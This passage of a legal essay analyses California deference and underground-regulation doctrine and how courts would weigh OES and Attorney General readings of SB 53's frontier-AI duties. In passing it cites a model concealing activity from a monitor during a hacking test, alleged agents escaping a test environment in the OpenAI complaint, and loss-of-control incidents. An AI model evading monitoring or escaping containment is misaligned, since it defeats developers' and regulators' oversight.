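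Hirsch and Dickenson had a stronger objection to the evidence behind that reading. Rodríguez relied heavily on a Senate analysis which said the bill would prevent costs from shifting to customers without solar panels. According to the petition, the analysis described an August 2013 draft, and the Senate deleted the cost-shift wording in early September, before the bill passed. The purpose Rodríguez quoted does closely match the wording the petition describes as deleted. The deletion weakens the analysis as evidence of what legislators meant, but it does not prove that they had stopped caring about cost shifts. They may have thought that the new requirement to balance costs and benefits dealt with cost shifts. The dispute over SB 53's "approaches" involves the same kind of argument from deleted wording.

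One case cannot show how often the standard of review changes the result. This tariff was unusually likely to survive both standards because it was backed by an express delegation, loosely worded objectives and a long public record. A rule that depended on a doubtful reading of a precise term would be more likely to pass under *Greyhound* and fail under *Yamaha*. The tariff's classification as quasi-legislative also mattered. If the Commission had merely given its opinion on what the 2013 statute required, its choice of valuation method would have had only the power to persuade.

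The Court of Appeal refused to rehear the case on April 1, 2026. The groups announced their new petition to the California Supreme Court on April 20 in the Center for Biological Diversity's *California's Regressive Rooftop Solar Policy Hit With Second Appeal* (2026). A published Court of Appeal opinion ordinarily binds every trial court in California, but while the Supreme Court reviews it, lawyers can cite it only as persuasive. If the Supreme Court denies the petition, the March opinion remains a binding example of how to apply *Yamaha* to a Commission rule.

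### A valid reading, an invalid rule

A court can invalidate a reasonable rule that is within an agency's authority if the agency did not follow the required procedure, as happened to the State Board of Equalization, the tax agency from *Yamaha*, in *Western States Petroleum Association v. State Board of Equalization* (2013).

If a property's market value falls below its Proposition 13 limit, the owner pays tax on the lower figure. Oil refineries include land, which usually gains value, and heavy equipment, which usually loses it. Assessors had usually tested the equipment separately for a fall in value, but in 2006 the Board adopted a regulation under which they would generally value a refinery's land and equipment together.

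The change could raise a refinery's taxes considerably. Suppose its land has a taxable limit of $100 million and a market value of $150 million, and its equipment has a limit of $100 million but is now worth $60 million. If the assessor values them separately, the owner pays tax on $100 million for the land and $60 million for the equipment, or $160 million in total. If the assessor values them together, the land's gain offsets the equipment's entire loss. Their combined market value is $210 million, which is above their combined limit of $200 million, so the owner pays tax on $200 million.

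The oil industry's trade association argued that the Board's rule conflicted with the property tax statute. The statute measures a decline in value by the unit that people in the market commonly buy and sell, "or that is normally valued separately". The association relied on the second test because assessors had long valued equipment separately. Justice Goodwin Liu, writing for the California Supreme Court, interpreted the statute independently and concluded that the Board could use the first test. Because the Board had evidence that refineries usually change hands as a unit, the court found its rule valid in substance.

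The Board still lost because the court held that it had not adequately assessed the regulation's economic impact on California businesses, which the APA requires an agency to do before adopting a regulation. The court invalidated the whole regulation on that ground, even though it had agreed with the Board about the statute. The Board could propose the same rule again with a proper assessment.

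## Guidance and enforcement positions issued without rulemaking in California

The Board of Equalization lost the refinery case because it did one part of the rulemaking procedure badly. Other agencies skip the procedure and put their reading of a law in a manual, a bulletin or a web page. If that reading is a general rule, California calls it an underground regulation, and the agency gains no deference by publishing it.

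Suppose OES posted an FAQ answer saying that every frontier AI framework must name the events that trigger outside evaluation. Before a judge weighed that answer under the *Yamaha* factors, a developer could object that OES had no right to issue it in that form.

### What counts as a regulation

The APA's broad definition of a regulation, quoted on the California Office of Administrative Law's *underground regulations* page, covers "every rule, regulation, order, or standard of general application" that a state agency adopts "to implement, interpret, or make specific the law enforced or administered by it". It also covers rules on the agency's own procedure. An agency may not issue, use or enforce such a rule, whatever it calls it, without first publishing the text with reasons, taking comments and answering them in writing, and sending the file to the Office of Administrative Law for review.

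Federal agencies can issue interpretive rules without notice and comment. California is stricter because its definition of a regulation includes rules that "interpret" the law. In *Armistead v. State Personnel Board* (1978), Justice Newman observed that California's legislature had wanted to cover many more rules than Congress did.

James Armistead, who worked for the state's Department of Water Resources, submitted a resignation in December 1974 and withdrew it six days later. The department accepted the resignation anyway, relying on a manual in which the State Personnel Board had written that employees could withdraw a resignation only with their employer's approval. The Board had not adopted this rule through the APA's rulemaking process, and it screened outsiders' requests to see the manual.

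The Board argued that even an invalid rule deserved some weight as the administrators' interpretation. Newman replied that Armistead was among those the APA entitled to a hearing before the rule took effect, and that deferring to the Board "would permit an agency to flout the APA". He quoted a 1950s legislative committee that had found many agencies avoiding the act with "house rules", which they called policies, interpretations, guides or standards.

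### The test from Tidewater

Tidewater Marine Western carried workers and supplies by boat to oil platforms in the Santa Barbara Channel. Its crews were on duty 12 hours a day for a flat daily rate, without overtime pay. The Division of Labor Standards Enforcement, which enforces California's wage rules, had at first decided case by case whether those rules protected seamen, based on factors such as how far the boat travelled from the coast and where the sailor lived. It later replaced this approach with a sentence in a staff manual that applied the wage rules to crew members who lived in California, had signed their employment contracts there, and worked on boats that sailed only between California ports or returned to the same port.

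Justice Chin (1996), in *Tidewater Marine Western, Inc. v. Bradshaw*, held for a unanimous California Supreme Court that this sentence was a regulation. He used a two-part test:

- The agency must intend the rule to apply generally. It need not cover everyone, as long as it declares how the agency will decide a certain class of cases.
- The rule must implement, interpret or make specific the law that the agency enforces or administers, or govern the agency's procedure.

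The manual met both parts, so the rule was void. The division asked the court to defer to its reading anyway, citing more than 80 years of experience, but Chin followed *Armistead* and gave that reading no weight.

The hypothetical OES answer would clearly meet the first part because it covers every framework. The second part depends on whether OES administers the framework duties or only the reporting duties. If it administers only the reporting duties, OES could argue that the APA does not cover its answer. That argument would help OES little, because under *Yamaha* courts give less weight to an agency's reading of a law it does not administer.

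Michael Asimow, the law professor whose factors Brown later adopted in *Yamaha*, argued on the division's side. He said that the APA's procedures apply to "quasi-legislative" power, and that an agency does not use that power when it merely interprets a law, because courts need not follow its interpretation. Chin answered that to the extent courts must defer to these interpretations, they are rules of law, and the public "disregards them at its peril". He also noted that the definition expressly includes rules that interpret.

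Asimow's stronger argument was practical. The full rulemaking procedure is slow and expensive, so agencies may avoid it by instructing their staff orally, deciding everything case by case or ignoring the act. The public then gets less guidance, or guidance that a court can strike down. Chin called these concerns serious but left it to the legislature to create any exception.

Both sides of that argument apply to SB 53. AI companies need answers quickly, and a formal rule could be out of date soon after adoption. But Chin also reasoned that a regulated company is often best placed to warn an agency about a rule's unintended effects. That seems especially true of AI developers, who know far more about their own testing than any state office.

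### Void but possibly correct

The *Tidewater* court agreed with the employers in rejecting the division's manual, but they still lost the case. The court read the wage rules for itself and concluded that they covered the boat crews. Chin pointed out that if courts could not apply a law after rejecting an improperly adopted rule that restated it, an agency could in effect repeal the law by issuing such a rule.

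In *Alvarado v. Dart Container Corp. of California* (2018), the California Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to overtime pay. Dart Container paid warehouse workers a flat $15 bonus for each weekend shift they completed. Overtime pay in California is usually one and a half times a worker's "regular rate of pay", which includes such bonuses. Neither the statute nor the relevant wage order specifies how to convert a flat bonus into an hourly rate.

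Dart divided the bonus by all the hours a person had worked, including overtime, and paid half the resulting rate for each overtime hour. Hector Alvarado, the worker who sued, wanted the bonus divided only by regular hours, as in the labor division's manual, and one and a half times the resulting rate paid for each overtime hour. For someone with one bonus, 40 regular hours and 10 overtime hours in a week, Dart's method adds $1.50 to overtime pay and Alvarado's adds about $5.63.

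The lower courts found the manual void, concluded that California had no law on the point, and accepted Dart's method because it complied with a federal regulation. The Supreme Court agreed that the manual's rule was void but reversed, because the statute and the wage order still applied and courts had to interpret them. The court adopted the manual's basic reading. Dart asked the court to apply the ruling only to future cases, because the company had relied on *Tidewater* in ignoring the manual. The court refused, and Chin, who wrote the majority opinion, added that Dart could have predicted the result because the division had published that reading.

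A developer would therefore take a risk by ignoring guidance just because it is void. Even if OES's answer about trigger events were an underground regulation, a court could still read "approaches" as OES does and impose a penalty.

The justices in *Alvarado* were less clear about how much weight courts should give a void rule. The majority wrote that it gets no special deference but keeps "its power to persuade", and that judges should consider the agency's expertise and any sign that senior officials had thought about the matter carefully. Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye emphasized in a separate opinion that the interpretation's place in the manual earned it "no weight". Three justices joined her, two of whom had also joined the majority. She regretted that the division had not adopted a formal regulation in the two decades since *Tidewater*, because a regulation would have carried more weight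 and given employers and workers a firmer basis for planning.

The *Alvarado* majority's approach is hard to reconcile with *Armistead*. An interpretive rule has only the power to persuade even when an agency adopts it properly, so the agency loses little by skipping the procedure if judges also give weight to the expertise and deliberation behind a void rule. The majority relied on *Yamaha*, but it also explained that the tax annotations in that case were not regulations, because they essentially restated earlier decisions and advice letters. *Yamaha* is therefore weak support for giving weight to a rule that the agency had no right to issue. A judge could follow both lines of cases by considering the agency's arguments on their merits without giving them extra weight because an agency made them, although the majority went somewhat further than that.

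### A hazardous-materials fee for office supplies

An agency can create an underground regulation without writing it down. A 1989 law required the Department of Toxic Substances Control to list each year the types of companies whose activities in California involved hazardous materials, such as using or storing them. Corporations of a listed type with at least 50 employees in California had to pay a fee of hundreds or thousands of dollars. The department listed virtually every type of business, reasoning that all of them use fluorescent lights, batteries, printer toner or correction fluid, which it counted as hazardous materials.

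Morning Star, which supplied labor to tomato processors, paid $4,761.92 under protest for the years 1993 to 1996. It admitted that its offices contained such items but denied that the legislature had meant to charge a company like it. The Court of Appeal ruled for the state, partly because the department had never put its view in a written policy.

In *Morning Star v. SBE* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied *Tidewater*'s test and reversed. The department's view applied generally, because the officials who handled refund claims checked only whether the claimant was a corporation, had 50 employees and lacked a statutory exemption. It also interpreted the law, because the department had decided what "hazardous materials" were and what counted as using them. Justice Moreno, writing for a unanimous court, declined to let an agency escape the APA "by driving its regulations further underground".

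The department then relied on an exception for a rule that states "the only legally tenable interpretation" of a law. Moreno read this exception narrowly, as applying only if the law can reasonably be read one way, so that the agency's decision is practically automatic. Even the best interpretation can fail this test, because otherwise every agency that read a law correctly could skip the procedure. Here one definition referred to materials that pose a "significant" hazard, and a reasonable person could doubt that a bottle of correction fluid does. The legislature had also told the department to sort businesses by type every year, which would be odd if it meant to charge all of them.

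SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk depends on a similar word, "material". An agency that issued a general probability threshold for "material" risk, such as one chance in a thousand, could hardly argue that the statute allowed no other number.

The court did not decide whether Morning Star owed the fee. In *Tidewater*, the judges could interpret the wage rules about as well as the agency could, but the hazardous-materials law depended on chemical tests and on facts about other businesses that were not in the record. The court sent the refund claim back for a new decision without the invalid rule. It also kept the existing fee system in place while the department had a reasonable opportunity to adopt a proper regulation, because the program needed the money.

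A judge in an SB 53 penalty case would find it harder to postpone the question this way, because the Attorney General brings the case directly to court and there is no earlier agency decision to send back. The judge would probably have to interpret "material" with the help of expert witnesses.

### What agencies can say without the procedure

*Tidewater* lets agencies advise individuals, decide cases and publish summaries of what they have done without rulemaking. The APA adds several more exemptions, which are reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Government Code* and on FindLaw. The following seem most relevant to a law like SB 53.

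| What the agency does | Main limit |
|---|---|
| Answers one company's question in an advice letter | The agency cannot turn the answer into a general policy |
| Interprets the law while deciding a particular case | Its reasoning may persuade in similar cases but is not a general rule |
| Summarizes its earlier decisions and letters | It cannot add commentary, and the summary is no more binding than its sources |
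| States the only legally tenable reading | The law must leave no reasonable alternative |
| Issues a form with instructions | It still needs a regulation if one is necessary to implement the law behind the form |
| Manages its own internal affairs | The rule must not decide the rights of people outside the agency's management |
| Gives staff confidential criteria for investigations or lawsuits | Disclosure must threaten a listed harm, such as giving the state's opponent an improper advantage |
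| Issues a rule for a named person or a group | The rule must not apply generally throughout the state |

After the court voided its policy in *Tidewater*, the labor division used the exception for summaries, revising its manual to cite the decisions and advice letters behind its policies where it had them. According to *Alvarado*, courts give such a policy the same deference as the decision or letter it restates, which can be considerable. The policy on flat bonuses cited no earlier decision or letter, so it remained void.

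An agency that regulates only a few companies may be tempted to rely on the exemption for named persons and groups. OES could write to each large developer by name and give them all the same instruction. A court would probably see this as a general rule, because under *Tidewater* a rule is general if it declares how the agency will treat a class of cases, and a class can be small. A letter that answers one developer's question about its own framework is much less likely to be seen that way, though other developers would learn little from it about what they must do.

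### Challenging an underground regulation

A developer that objects to informal guidance can petition the California Office of Administrative Law (OAL) or go to court. OAL's *How to File a Petition with OAL to Challenge a Rule* (2023) requires a petitioner to supply the rule, evidence that the agency has issued or used it, a legal argument that it is a regulation, and an explanation of why the issue has considerable public importance. The petitioner must also send the agency a copy of the petition.

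The office has 60 days to accept or decline a complete petition. If it accepts, it publishes the petition or a summary. The agency then has 45 days to respond, the petitioner has 15 days to reply, and the office must decide within 120 days of publication. The office can decline a petition if a court is already considering the issue or if the office lacks staff. A refusal has no bearing on whether the petitioner is right.

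The California Office of Administrative Law gives a legal opinion, but only a court can order an agency to stop using a rule. The office's *underground regulation determinations* page lists decisions going back to 2006, including some from 2026 but none from 2025.

A company can go to court without filing a petition first. *Government Code section 11350*, on Public.Law, lets any interested person ask a superior court to declare whether a regulation is valid. A company can also raise the objection in a dispute that has already begun, as Morning Star did in its refund case and Dart did when its employee sued. Someone already in a lawsuit over a rule cannot use a later determination from the Office of Administrative Law in that lawsuit, so a developer that wants the office's support would need to petition before the Attorney General sues.

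### Formal opinions of the Attorney General

The Attorney General interprets laws as a legal adviser to the state and as a lawyer in court, and judges treat the two roles differently. State officials, legislators and district attorneys can request a formal written opinion. These opinions do not bind courts, but the California Supreme Court wrote in *California Association of Psychology Providers v. Rank* (1990) that they deserve great weight. One reason is that courts presume the legislature knows about the opinions, so if it does not amend the statute, it may have accepted the Attorney General's reading.

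A formal opinion also tends to have qualities that judges value under *Yamaha*. It answers the question directly and gives reasons, and the Attorney General's office usually writes it before anyone has sued over the issue. But because the Attorney General also enforces SB 53, a developer could argue that an opinion widening developers' duties came from a future opponent in court. A court might then rely more on the opinion's reasoning than on the Attorney General's authority.

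An enforcement guide differs from a formal opinion, even if the same lawyers write both. If the Attorney General announced in a guide that every framework must name trigger events, the guide would interpret a law the office enforces and apply to a whole class of companies. It would therefore seem to be a regulation under *Tidewater*'s test, and it would be void unless the office had adopted it under the APA or an exemption applied.

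### Positions taken in a lawsuit

The leading California case on litigating positions involved Culligan Water Conditioning of Bellflower, which installed water-softening units in customers' homes and regularly replaced them when they stopped working. It had bought 2,000 of these units from another Culligan business without paying sales tax. The company owed tax on its income from the units if it was leasing them to customers, but not if it was providing a service. A state auditor decided that the arrangement was a lease and charged the company $15,164.03, including interest.

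In *Culligan Water Conditioning v. State Bd. of Equalization*, Justice Sullivan (1976), writing for a unanimous California Supreme Court, rejected the Board of Equalization's argument that courts could overturn this classification only if it was arbitrary or had no rational basis. The Board had adopted no regulation or interpretive ruling on how the tax applied to the industry's exchange units. Its auditor had applied two general regulations to one company, so the Board's view was "merely its litigating position in this particular matter". Sullivan also disapproved two appellate decisions to the extent that they gave similar deference to positions the Board had announced in tax bulletins or individual audits.

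The court still gave the Board's view "appropriate weight", without saying how much. It then examined the facts and agreed with the Board. It reasoned that customers controlled the units in a practical sense, because they could use them by turning on a tap, and that they wanted a working softener rather than the labor of Culligan's employees.

*Culligan* concerned a tax agency, but its reasoning applies at least as well to an attorney general who first interprets SB 53 in a complaint. A lawyer drafting a complaint already knows what the company did and has a reason to choose whichever reading makes that conduct unlawful. Nobody outside the office has had a chance to comment on the reading, and the same office may take a different position in the next case. The company also had no opportunity to follow the reading before it acted, which is a serious objection when the state seeks a penalty.

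The best argument for giving the position more weight is that the legislature made the Attorney General the only enforcer of these penalties. The office will investigate several developers and may learn from confidential records which vague commitments conceal poor practices, while individual judges will see only the cases that reach them. If the office also lacks power to make rules about frameworks, lawsuits may be its main way to develop a consistent interpretation, and courts that ignored its position would lose the benefit of its experience.

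This argument is fairly weak in a first case, when the office has little experience with the statute. It becomes stronger if the Attorney General takes the same position against several companies, explains it each time, and keeps it when it hurts the state's case. Even then, it justifies careful attention from courts rather than acceptance of any reasonable reading the office offers, because the office would otherwise gain lawmaking power through litigation that the legislature withheld.

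## What SB 53 lets California's agencies decide

Three state offices administer SB 53. OES receives reports from developers, the Department of Technology advises the legislature on definitions, and the Attorney General sues for penalties. The duties on developers are in sections 22757.10 to 22757.16 of the Business and Professions Code. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* contains the framework duties, and Counsel Stack reproduces section 22757.13, which contains the OES provisions.

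The words "may adopt regulations" appear only once in the enacted text of SB 53, in a provision that lets OES designate federal rules that developers may follow in place of California's incident-reporting rules. No provision gives OES or any other office a general power to make regulations about frontier AI frameworks.

### Incident reports and risk summaries

The act required OES to set up two reporting channels, one of which is for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents. That channel must collect the incident's date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, which may be the police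 rather than OES.

Large developers use the other channel, which is confidential, to send OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They send the summaries every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that they choose.

OES has to interpret the statute to run these channels. Suppose a developer announces that it will send its summaries once a year. OES could reply by letter that a year is too long because the models change every few months. The APA allows such advice to one company without rulemaking, and a judge could consider the letter when deciding what "reasonable" means. If OES told every developer to send summaries at least every six months, it would be making a general rule, which requires a regulation.

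OES may not have the power to adopt that regulation. The APA governs how agencies make rules, but the power to make them has to come from another statute. OES's best argument is that its duty to establish a reporting mechanism implies a power to settle the details, such as the file format or an extra question about how many AI agents took part. The argument is reasonable for procedural details, since nobody could run a reporting system without deciding them. It is much weaker for the schedule, which the legislature left to developers, and for which events developers must report, which the legislature defined itself.

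OES cannot announce a general reading of "critical safety incident" without adopting a regulation, and it may lack the authority to adopt one. In that case, it would have to work mostly by advising individual companies.

The text of SB 53 also rules out some readings, even if OES favors them. The law defines "critical safety incident" twice. The definition in its whistleblower provisions covers the theft of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) if the theft causes death, injury or property damage. The corresponding part of the definition for developers' reports covers such a theft only if it causes death or bodily injury. An OES instruction to report every theft that damages property would contradict the legislature's choice of words, and OES's expertise in cybersecurity would not make the instruction valid.

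### Designating a federal rule

OES's one express power to make regulations is to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting that developers may follow instead of California's standards. The document's standards must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and the document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. Once a developer declares to OES that it will follow the designated federal standard, California treats it as complying with SB 53's incident-reporting section for as long as it follows that standard. If the developer breaks the federal standard, it violates SB 53. OES must revoke the designation if the federal document stops meeting the conditions.

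A regulation of this kind would be quasi-legislative, because the legislature expressly delegated the power to make it and the regulation changes what developers must do. If valid, it would bind the courts. It could also give legal force to a federal guidance document that is not binding under federal law, at least for developers that opted in.

A federal agency might require reports only of incidents that injured someone, and OES might designate that rule. An AI safety group could then object that the rule leaves out incidents in which a model deceives its developers without hurting anyone, which California's definition includes. A court would decide for itself what "substantially equivalent" means, and it would probably strike down the designation of a rule that omitted a whole category of incident. If the federal rule covered the same incidents but allowed 18 days instead of 15, the court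 would have more reason to leave the comparison to OES.

OES cannot make that comparison without interpreting California's own definition, so the explanation it published with a proposed designation could contain its first detailed account of terms such as "materially increased catastrophic risk". Courts would have to follow the designation, but they could reject the account of California's terms if it did not persuade them. The account would still deserve more attention than an answer on a web page, because outsiders could have commented on it.

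OES has some reason to use the power sparingly, because a designated federal rule need not require any report to California, and OES could stop receiving reports of the incidents that would give it experience. The power covers only incident reporting, so a developer that follows a designated federal rule must still write, publish and comply with a framework under California law.

### Recommendations on definitions

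By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It has to consider federal and international thresholds, comments from industry and academics, whether a company can tell before training a model that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

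The department cannot change a definition itself. If it recommended raising the computing threshold tenfold, a court would keep applying 10^26 operations until the legislature amended the act. The department's assignment also leaves out the terms most likely to cause disputes, including "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident".

Parties to a lawsuit could still cite a recommendation. If the department proposed widening "frontier model" to include small models trained on the outputs of larger ones, the developer of a small model would cite the proposal as evidence that the current definition excludes its model. A court should give that argument little weight, because the department's job is to say what the definition should be, and it might recommend new wording just to clarify the existing rule.

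Earlier drafts of SB 53 gave the Attorney General direct power to make rules about these definitions, according to *California's SB 53*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a technology policy organisation. The final bill replaced that power with recommendations from the department.

### Penalties and the Attorney General

The final act gives the Attorney General no rulemaking power. If a large frontier developer fails to report an incident or to send OES a required risk summary, the office can seek the same penalties as for framework violations. The court sets the amount based on the violation's severity. The penalty section does not cover smaller frontier developers, although they too must report incidents and publish basic information about new models.

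The Attorney General also receives reports from whistleblowers and, starting in 2027, must summarize them each year. The office could learn a good deal from these reports about how companies apply their frameworks, but they do not add to its legal powers. It will probably state its readings of the framework duties in complaints, settlements and, if an official asks for one, a formal opinion.

SB 53 may also keep some of the most useful evidence from the Attorney General. The act allows OES to pass incident reports to "appropriate state agencies", but that provision omits the internal-use summaries, and OES must restrict reports on internal use to personnel with "a specific need to know". A lawyer preparing a penalty case might qualify, but a developer could argue that the legislature meant only OES's own staff. The Attorney General could try to subpoena the same information from the developer.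 Without that information, the office would have less experience to support its reading of a term like "material".

### Possible sources of wider power

OES might look beyond the regulation provision for authority over frameworks, to the clause that requires courts to construe SB 53 liberally. That clause may support a more demanding reading of "approaches", but it concerns only what the act means. Reading it as a grant of rulemaking power would be odd, because the framework provisions mention OES only as the recipient of internal-use summaries.

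The implied-delegation theory from *Moore*, the accountancy case, doesn't help much either, because it depends on a general power to make regulations, which SB 53 does not give OES.

The California Emergency Services Act, the general law under which OES coordinates disaster response, gives the Governor power to issue orders and regulations with the force of law, and wider powers in a proclaimed state of emergency. A governor might use these powers if an AI system were threatening lives. But orders issued for an emergency end with it, and the main power belongs to the Governor rather than to OES. The Act also seems a weak basis for a permanent rule that every framework must name the events that trigger outside evaluation. Such a rule would have little to do with responding to a particular disaster, and it would bypass SB 53, in which the legislature dealt with frameworks specifically.

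The Governor's office does not seem to think existing law settles the matter. Its November 2026 recommendations present the authority to order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model as new. If the state needs new legislation to shut down a dangerous model, it is hard to argue that the emergency laws already let OES specify the contents of a safety document.

### The rulemaking body in SB 1047

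Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had proposed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, the year before. It would have required safety testing, annual outside audits and the ability to shut down the most powerful models. It would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models within the Government Operations Agency. Subject to the board's approval, the agency would have issued regulations updating the computing thresholds for coverage and setting binding audit requirements. Both chambers passed the bill (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*), but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

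A developer would argue that SB 53's silence about rulemaking is deliberate, because legislators had voted a year earlier to create a body with power to regulate frontier AI and then passed a narrower bill without one. That bill gave OES a single, closely defined power to make regulations. A California Assembly committee analysis noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for disclosures and simply requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk.

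The state could answer that the missing board is weak evidence because it came from a different bill, SB 1047. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill, so the board's absence from SB 53 may reflect his objections more than legislators' views of what OES should do. The board's regulations would have dealt with coverage and auditors, and SB 53 requires no audits. Dropping the board is therefore little evidence of how much detail a framework needs. The Assembly committee's description doesn't settle that question either, because the committee had used almost the same sentence about an earlier draft, which called the document a safety and security protocol.

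The developer has the better argument on binding power, mainly because the legislature removed the Attorney General's proposed rulemaking power from SB 53 before passing it. That removal is better evidence of intent than a comparison with SB 1047. A judge who found an implied power over frameworks would have to explain why the legislature spelled out the conditions for designating federal rules but left a much broader power unstated.

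The inference is weaker support for a developer's argument that courts should ignore OES's views altogether. An agency's reading can persuade a court without any delegated lawmaking power, as the tax annotations in *Yamaha* eventually did. OES's lack of rulemaking power therefore does not show that legislators wanted judges to disregard its experience.

The absence of a rulemaker may matter more for what the framework duties require. Because the act relies on companies to design their own risk practices, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, a developer could argue that the word "approaches" should be read to give it considerable room. A court does not defer to a company's reading of the law, but it could conclude on its own that the statute permits a range of approaches. The state would reply that companies may choose their methods but must describe them well enough for someone to check.

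### OES's claim to expertise

OES can reasonably claim to know more than a judge about AI incidents. It sees confidential incident reports and risk summaries, and it runs its reporting portal through its cybersecurity centre, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page shows. Cybersecurity expertise is relevant because the definition of catastrophic risk includes an AI system carrying out a cyberattack. OES is also gaining specialists in AI policy, such as Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report and now works there.

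The technical expertise of AI companies doesn't defeat this claim, because under the *Yamaha* factors a court compares the agency's expertise with its own. But it does make OES easier to contradict, since a developer can call its own engineers as witnesses, and they may know much more than OES about the model.

OES also has little experience, since it took on this role only in January 2026. It sees developers' summaries of their assessments rather than the assessments themselves, and SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a company or demand test results. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the AI policy advocacy group ARI, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. If ARI is right, OES may learn mostly what companies choose to tell it.

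The agency's expertise would help most with the part of the "critical safety incident" definition that covers deceptive models. Suppose a model hides its activity from a monitoring system during a test of its hacking skills. The developer need not report the event if the test was "designed to elicit this behavior". Officials who had reviewed dozens of incidents might be able to explain how a test of hacking ability differs from a test of deception, and which kinds of concealment increase the risk of a catastrophe. If senior officials explained this in writing after hearing from developers, a court would have good reason to consider their reading carefully.

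The same officials could help a court much less in deciding what a framework must contain. Developers publish their frameworks on their own websites and do not have to submit them to OES, so a judge can read one as easily as OES can. OES receives summaries about internal use, one of the ten subjects a framework must cover. Those summaries might help prove that a company broke a promise about internal use, but they would do little to show how specific the promise had to be.

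The table shows how the California tests apply to the main actions these offices might take, assuming a court has found no wider grant of power.

| Act | Legal kind | Likely weight in court |
|---|---|---|
| OES designates a federal incident-reporting rule by regulation | Quasi-legislative rule under an express delegation | Binding if the federal rule meets the statutory conditions and OES followed the APA |
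| OES adopts a regulation on the format of incident reports | Procedural rule under a power that the reporting duty may imply | Probably binding on format, but not on which events count |
| OES adopts a regulation explaining "critical safety incident" | Interpretive rule, if OES has authority to adopt it at all | Persuasive, with added weight for careful reasoning and public comment |
| OES posts the same explanation as an FAQ answer | Probably an underground regulation | Void as a rule, though a court may agree with the reasoning |
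| OES tells one developer whether its incident is reportable | Individual advice | Respectful attention, depending on the reasons |
| OES states what every framework must contain | General interpretation of duties it does not clearly administer | Little, and probably void if issued without rulemaking |
| OES publishes annual incident totals | Report to the legislature and Governor | Almost none on legal meaning, because totals come without legal reasons |
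| The Department of Technology recommends a new definition | Advice to the legislature | No binding force, and little bearing on the current definition |
| The Attorney General issues a formal opinion on frameworks | Legal advice to a public official | Potentially great, with some caution because the office also enforces the act |
| The Attorney General first states a reading in a penalty suit | Litigating position | Little at first, and more if the office applies it consistently |

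OES could persuade courts to give its views on incidents more weight by explaining them carefully and holding them consistently. Careful explanation would add less weight to its views on frameworks, because part of the objection is that the legislature did not clearly give OES responsibility for them.

### The first year in practice

OES's public page on the act lists where developers and the public can submit reports. It repeats some of the legislature's findings, quotes the provision on internal-use summaries and links to the bill. It does not explain "material", "extensively" or "approaches", and it lists no designated federal rule. By staying close to the statute, OES avoids creating an underground regulation, but it gives courts no interpretation to defer to.

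After the Hugging Face hack, Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September 2026 as part of a formal investigation (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16 (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). The central allegation is that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

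The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes a July attack that lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents. It alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped its testing environment. The caption cites California's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53's penalty section. SB 53 allows this because it leaves remedies under other laws in place.

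A court could decide a nuisance claim without interpreting SB 53. But the unfair competition law prohibits unlawful business practices, and a plaintiff can rely on a violation of another statute to prove one. If Bonta argued under that law that OpenAI had violated SB 53, the judge would have to interpret the act, and Bonta's reading would be a litigating position. OpenAI could point to the state's reported view that the hack fell below the reporting threshold. That view would make it harder for the state to claim deference for a broader reading of "critical safety incident", though it would not excuse a violation of the framework duties.

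The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives OpenAI some further support. Newsom signed it on September 18 and asked for recommendations on amending state law, including a possible update to the definition of critical safety incidents. The update would add "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. A developer would argue that this update would be unnecessary if the definition already covered those incidents. The state could answer that legislatures often amend statutes to remove doubt, and that Newsom asked only whether the change was feasible and likely to work. The order is better evidence that officials saw a gap or an ambiguity than of what the legislature meant in 2025.

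The order directed the Government Operations Agency to write the recommendations in consultation with OES. Two laws that Newsom signed earlier that month also gave the agency new responsibilities. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved organisations that check AI systems for safety, and the agency must publish the criteria for approving them by May 1, 2027. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors. According to Moses, neither law requires a developer to undergo an audit. The legislature placed both systems in the Government Code, apart from SB 53's duties on developers. It again chose an agency other than OES to set criteria, which makes a broad implied power for OES a little less plausible.

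The recommendations the Governor's office released on November 18 would change the position much more. They call for baseline standards set by the state, independent testing throughout a model's development, wider incident reporting and a power to limit AI systems that design their own successors. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The wording of any power that legislation delegates to an agency will matter as much as the standards themselves, because an agency told to "adopt regulations" on frameworks could bind the courts, while one told to "issue guidance" might not.

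New legislation may also take time to affect disputes. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January unless they pass as urgent measures with a two-thirds vote. If an ordinary bill passed in 2027, the 2025 wording would therefore stay in force for the rest of that year, and courts would probably still apply it to violations from before the change.

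## When New York courts defer to an agency's reading of a statute

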